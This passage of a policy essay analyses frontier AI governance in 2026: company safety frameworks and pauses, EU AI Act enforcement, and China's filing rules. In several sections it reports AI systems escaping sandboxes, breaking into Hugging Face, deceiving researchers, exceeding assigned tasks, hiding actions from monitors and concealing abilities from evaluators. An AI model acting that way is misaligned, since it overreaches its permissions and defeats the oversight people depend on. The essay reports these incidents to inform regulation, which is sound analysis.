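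Two new documents fill part of the gap. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and can change. In February, for example, Anthropic set out to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It has to show a report to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

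An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

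Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic does not promise to wait if a rival is close behind and careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. The leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The one procedural check is that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

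Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

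Critics object more to the broken expectation than to the reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

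The critics have the stronger case in this dispute. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it under competition. Anthropic withdrew the pledge when, by its own account, it had not yet faced a situation that would have required it to pause while rivals continued. It explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But it did not publish a marked-up text for this revision, though it has for five others, and Zhu counts 58 of the 86 material changes as silent on the strict measure.

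### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than many people thought. Version 2.2 of the policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Other companies have similar clauses.

| Company | How rivals affect the rule |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It can cite a small increase in risk relative to competitors when justifying a release. |
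| Meta | Its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. |
| OpenAI | Its April 2025 framework let it adjust requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly. |

Meta's clause has the sharpest effect. If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables anything. Google DeepMind's clause can let risk build up gradually. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, seven releases can nearly double the accepted risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, replies that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a fair description of the incentive, and it is also a good argument for having someone other than the companies set the thresholds.

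### Pauses and withheld models

Companies have nevertheless given up time and revenue. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Several larger interruptions followed in the second half of the year, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

| Decision | Status at the end of November 2026 |
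|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Over. OpenAI put the pause at two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| August: Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Anthropic said this would take or had taken several weeks |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Over. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| September: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
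| November: Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | In force. Early training of the next model will start in January instead of November |

OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to run in, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

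No legislature could have intervened that quickly. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

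According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the withheld model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI explained that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers would have noticed these failures, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model. The replacement arrived about seven weeks later.

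Anthropic's November decision is better evidence of restraint because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no specific safety or security problem forced it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the six extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect model weights better. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One rise in a share price proves little, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

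If AI progress doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, so the pauses were short even by the industry's own measure. They also had little to do with written promises, since Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its pledge to do so. A company's framework turned out to be a poor guide to its conduct in both directions, so a rival can't easily rely on it when deciding whether to slow down too.

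### Why developers asked for outside rules

By early 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Employees at AI companies argued for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and later in September it joined other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord.

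Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He argues that the risks depend heavily on how companies build AI and on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Scripps News reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company, and measures against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

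Compliance costs are only part of the objection that regulation protects the leading companies. Anthropic agrees that regulators should try to limit those costs for smaller developers. But if everyone has to move at the same speed, whoever is ahead stays ahead, even if compliance costs nothing. Rules modelled on existing safety frameworks would also be easy for the leading companies to follow, because they wrote those frameworks and already employ people to carry them out.

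Part of the reply is that Amodei's proposals go beyond what the leading companies do now, and some would mainly restrict those companies. For example, a limit on using AI to build its successor affects only companies whose models are good enough to do that work, so a start-up with a weaker model could carry on and catch up. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also presents his list as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, meaning federal law that would displace state AI laws. A company that only wanted protection from stricter rules would be more likely to ask for a maximum and support preemption.

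thezvi's own complaint is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, thezvi doubts that the good done by the example is worth the extra speed. The reply about incumbents does not answer this criticism. Until common rules exist, Anthropic is still adding to the pressure on everyone else.

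## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has common rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based in the United States and China. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. That approach didn't suit a model that can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions. In 2023, with ChatGPT already in wide use, the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated separate duties for general-purpose models.

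| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Parliament and governments adopt the Act | 18 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | First duties on new general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| August 2027 | The duties reach models released before August 2025 | 56 |

Time horizons doubled every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 32 months is about seven doublings and 44 months is almost ten. But more than half of the 44 months came after the legislators finished. They wrote waiting periods into the Act so companies could prepare and the Commission could set up the AI Office. Some of the preparation still ran late. The Act called for a Code of Practice, a detailed guide to compliance, by 2 May 2025, but the experts who drafted it published it on 10 July,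 about three weeks before the duties began.

Because the power to enforce the first duties came a year after the duties themselves, the Commission could ask to examine Claude Mythos Preview but could not insist when Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations in spring 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its technology, according to KFGO, but talks with Anthropic had not got that far. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said compliance with such requests would become mandatory only in August.

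### What a frontier developer has to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, their developers must:

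- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Developers of open-weight models can skip some of the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. These rules go further than a transparency law because companies must reduce risks as well as describe them, but they do not require companies to obtain a license.

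The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and the Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts among the chapter's security measures. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas it could have avoided the White House commitments of 2023 by not joining them.

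The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For any larger company, the maximum fine equals about 11 days' turnover, which the company might accept in order to release a model months before a rival.

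Losing the European market would hurt more. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common approximation for the number of operations is

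6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Training computation is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas a test of capabilities needs a working model. Small developers can also easily tell that they are below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. California later used the same measure in its own law, with a threshold ten times as high.

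The 10^25 threshold excludes the computation used to answer queries, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many, and may be much better.

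R1, DeepSeek's answer to OpenAI's o1, is a real example of the problem. DeepSeek reports that the model underneath R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The further training that taught R1 to reason also counts, but it would have had to triple the total for R1 to reach the threshold.

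A capable model below the threshold can still come under the stricter duties. According to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. But the threshold still makes a big difference for a small office, because the developer of a model above it has to show that the model is an exception, while the Commission has to notice a model below it and make the case for designating it.

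The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and for benchmarks to supplement the threshold. Legislators thus avoided the mistake in Marchant's air-pollution example. But they could not make the Commission act quickly, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

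It isn't obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach a given capability with less computation. But cheaper hardware lets more companies cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier, and the Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models at the time, which favours raising it. However, a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out, so a relative definition makes sense only if society's defences improve along with the frontier. The Commission mentions such adaptation as a reason for the list of models to change.

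For now the threshold is useful as a first filter, because the leading developers' largest models are probably well above it. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but they have to be revised even more often, as METR's trouble with the best models shows.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

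Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The one sent to more than 30 companies covered copyright and missing summaries of training data. The other covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and went to developers of advanced models, whose names and number the Commission did not publish. If Mondaq is right, far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about the safety of their models than the headlines suggest.

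Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. A different article covers requests to developers of general-purpose models, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failing to comply with such a request, or giving misleading answers, as grounds for a fine.

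Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

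On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

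The first requests came about six weeks after the mid-July break-in at Hugging Face, which is fast for a regulator, and the specific questions almost four months after the break-in. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. By the end of November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, the Commission had not announced any enforcement action (a penalty, an order or a lawsuit) against a frontier developer.

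The incidents may even fall outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and lawyers have told reporters that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code supports her on security, since it requires signatories to protect a model throughout that cycle. If the lawyers are right, however, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the EU's safety duties applied to it. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so the Act may cover some of the incidents and not others.

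Staffing limits how far the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. SaferAI estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The copyright requests, however, went to more than 30 companies.

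Civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a related problem in an open letter that Uuk summarises. The most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. A new whistleblower channel may help in the meantime, since employees can report problems that their company does not disclose.

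### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses while the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
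| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains the postponement by stating that the technical standards for compliance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen still opposed a delay in September 2025 and urged that the standards and authorities be ready in time. The Commission proposed the postponement two months later.

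Enforcing the original date would have penalised companies for missing requirements that nobody had finished explaining. But the delay lengthens an already long lag. The rules for recruitment software will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and the extra 16 months allow for about three and a half doublings at the rate since GPT-4.

The exemption for older systems makes the delay more harmful. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Every month of delay exempts more systems, which is a legal version of the lock-in that Askland describes.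 The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

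### The EU as a regulator of frontier AI

The EU's main advantage is its market of about 450 million people. This market gives the Commission much of the reach that a regulator needs in the race models, including over companies that refused to make voluntary promises. Arab 48 reports that the Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies too. Virkkunen also uses the race argument to justify regulation. She sees a clear risk that companies under competitive pressure will release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

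A single rulebook spares developers from dealing with 27 national laws and lets member states share scarce experts. The Act's history offers some support for central enforcement. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, whereas slow progress in setting up national authorities helped delay the high-risk rules. But the high-risk rules also depended on technical standards that were late at the European level, so the delay was not due to national authorities alone.

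The first argument against relying on the EU to regulate frontier AI is that the companies at the frontier are mostly American and Chinese, though Europe has some developers of large models, of which Mistral AI is the best known. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't stop a company in California from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. The US government can also retaliate. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Fear of such a response could make the Commission slower to fine an American AI company, though nothing public shows that it has.

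European users may also get new products later. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, and in 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Both cases mainly concerned data protection and came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they show that European regulation can delay a launch, but not how much the Act adds to delays. A delay can spare Europeans a faulty product, but it does not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against a European hospital.

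The EU can revise an AI law within two or three doublings, which weakens the objection that amendment is too slow. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but the Omnibus took just over eight months. Conditions were unusually favorable, though, because the August 2026 deadline was approaching and much of the revision reduced the work required of companies. An amendment extending safety duties to models used only inside a company would have no such deadline and would face more resistance from developers.

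## China's rules for generative AI

China's first binding rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final text, the Interim Measures, with six other agencies on 10 July, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

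| Step | China's Interim Measures | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2023, 4 months after ChatGPT | April 2021 (the Act as a whole), 19 months before ChatGPT |
| Adoption | July 2023, 7 months after | June 2024, 18 months after |
| First duties in force | August 2023, 8.5 months after | August 2025, 32 months after |

At one doubling every four and a half months, China's first duties arrived after just under two doublings and the EU's after about seven.

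The CAC could move quickly because it already had the legal powers and much of the procedure. In an overview of Chinese AI regulation, the law firm Han Kun traces the system to March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms began requiring influential services to file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Rules on synthetic media extended the filing duty in January 2023, and the Interim Measures applied the same procedure to generative AI. The legislature did not have to vote on the Interim Measures because they were departmental rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

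A regulator with delegated powers made China's rules quickly in 2023, but legislation on AI has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its work plan in June 2023. More than three years later, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

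### How a service reaches the public

The Interim Measures cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for companies entering the Chinese market, explains that this includes access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). The rules generally don't cover internal research or tools that only a company's own staff use.

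Services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability" must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. The phrase comes from China's internet controls and is unrelated to how dangerous a model is, but in practice it covers a wide range of services. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists an appliance maker's model, a hospital's health assistant and Beijing's citizen hotline among the registered applications.

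A company launching a service with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so, checking the training data and running a set of test questions.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them.
3. The national CAC decides whether to accept the filing and publishes the names of accepted services.
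4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

An application that uses another company's filed model goes through a shorter process. Its provider registers it with the local office, which normally does not review the model's original training again.

"Filing" works more like an approval than a notification. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* confirms that a company must complete it before offering a service to the public. China therefore comes closer than the EU to licensing public chatbots, though nobody needs the CAC's permission to train a model or use it internally.

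### What the assessment tests

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document listing the 31 risks that the assessment covers, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with terrorism and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, harm to people's rights and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

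The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The document also requires checks on samples of the training data.

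A 90% pass mark makes some sense for ordinary content moderation, where regulators can deal with the remaining bad answers later. It would be far too low for instructions on making a weapon, since a user may need only one correct answer. A sample of this size can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 similar questions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1000).

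### Filing at scale

The number of filed services has grown steadily. The figures below come from *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026), *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (Sabio, ABC Color, 2026) and the regulator's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
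|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

That is about 50 newly filed services a month in 2026. The totals are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color points out. Officials in Beijing said in February that individual guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is less than half the doubling time, so a model is unlikely to be obsolete by the time its company can launch it.

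Review has not prevented rapid adoption either, though adoption might have been faster without the rules. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*.

Foreign companies may face a longer wait. Apple released Apple Intelligence to American users in October 2024, but its filing in China was completed only on 8 July 2026. Apple also arranged to use Alibaba's Qwen model there, so the filing procedure cannot account for the whole delay. Sabio warns foreign companies that the requirements can affect where they host a model, how they handle data and which Chinese entity operates the service.

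Enforcement reaches well beyond the filed services. A July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Only 1,586 services and applications had been filed or registered by the end of June, so most of those products can't have had their own entry. Some may not have needed one, because the CAC's similar campaign in 2025 counted small programs inside other apps as products. The totals show that the regulator acts often, but they don't distinguish fraudulent face-swapping tools from chatbots that discussed banned subjects.

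### Labels and artificial companions

The CAC has kept adding rules for particular uses. In March 2025 it and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people and embed hidden information in the file. Platforms must check uploads for that information and warn users about content that appears to come from AI. On the day the measures took effect, DeepSeek announced that it had added labels and that users must not remove them. In February 2026, regulators acted against people spreading false information without AI labels, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month.

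Rules for services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction followed on 10 April 2026. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that companies must set safety requirements for every stage from deployment to closure and may not pass users' interaction data to third parties. Shortly before the rules took effect on 15 July, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was humanlike, so companies could still launch such products under the new rules.

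These rules changed products within months, but they deal with harms that a regulator can observe in a finished service, such as a missing label or a companion app's misuse of intimate conversations. Checking whether a model could break into a computer network requires a different kind of test.

### Severe risks: mostly guidance so far

China's main document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, published in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. It also warned that AI could help people without specialist training obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second version, published a year later, added a principle of preventing loss of control.

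TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is more specific. It describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators, refuse to shut down, or break out of a test environment and enter real systems to improve their scores. It also covers automated cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The framework appeared two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a short time for an official document.

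But the framework does not bind companies. In an interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. So by Liu's test, the framework does not end the governance lag on its own.

| Document | Legal status | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
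| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | The assessment concentrates on content and training data |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines from three agencies | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper actions |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | Covers deception, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted, but still a draft in September 2026 | Safety requirements for agents |

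The draft standard could matter more than the framework because companies would have to follow it. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Another state-led project, a safety benchmark for AI models, covers more familiar risks, including data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

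Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, writes in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that methods for testing risky autonomous abilities and monitoring models after deployment still need work. In her institute's tests, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under certain conditions. She recommends independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, and new tests after a major update or when a model gains access to more tools.

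It is unclear how well filing keeps up with model updates. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded changed details for only one filed service, although developers update their models far more often. If an ordinary update does not trigger a new review, a service can become much more capable while keeping the same filing number.

Open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish, create a larger gap because a user who downloads the weights can run the model without the filed service's filters. TC260 recognises that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The incident shows why testing a model's answers to sensitive questions would not be enough. It can't count as a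 failure of the Chinese review, because The Straits Times does not report whether Moonshot had filed K3 in China.

Adding more questions would not fully solve the problem. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that a model that hides a dangerous property during a test produces the same record as a model without it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This limits every regulator that relies on watching what a model does, including the EU's AI Office.

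### Speed and political control

Wen describes China's approach as taking small steps at a fast pace. He argues that stricter precautions for riskier uses and lighter ones elsewhere let regulation and innovation advance together. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly says that China gives equal weight to development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Framework 3.0 instead makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

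Foreign observers pay more attention to what Chinese officials mean by safety. ABC Color treats the requirement to respect socialist values as part of Beijing's control of online information. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, says that Framework 3.0 covers threats to the state's ideological security alongside the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators. The framework also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips. According to the commentary, China shares Americans' main fear, that AI will escape human control, and also fears that AI will escape state control.

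The two accounts are compatible, because a review can protect users from fraud and also stop a chatbot from criticising the government, and the same officials can enforce both kinds of rule. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ mainly in how they describe and rank them. But a company that spends its preparation time on political questions has less time for other tests, and a model may pass the review only because it is good at avoiding forbidden subjects.

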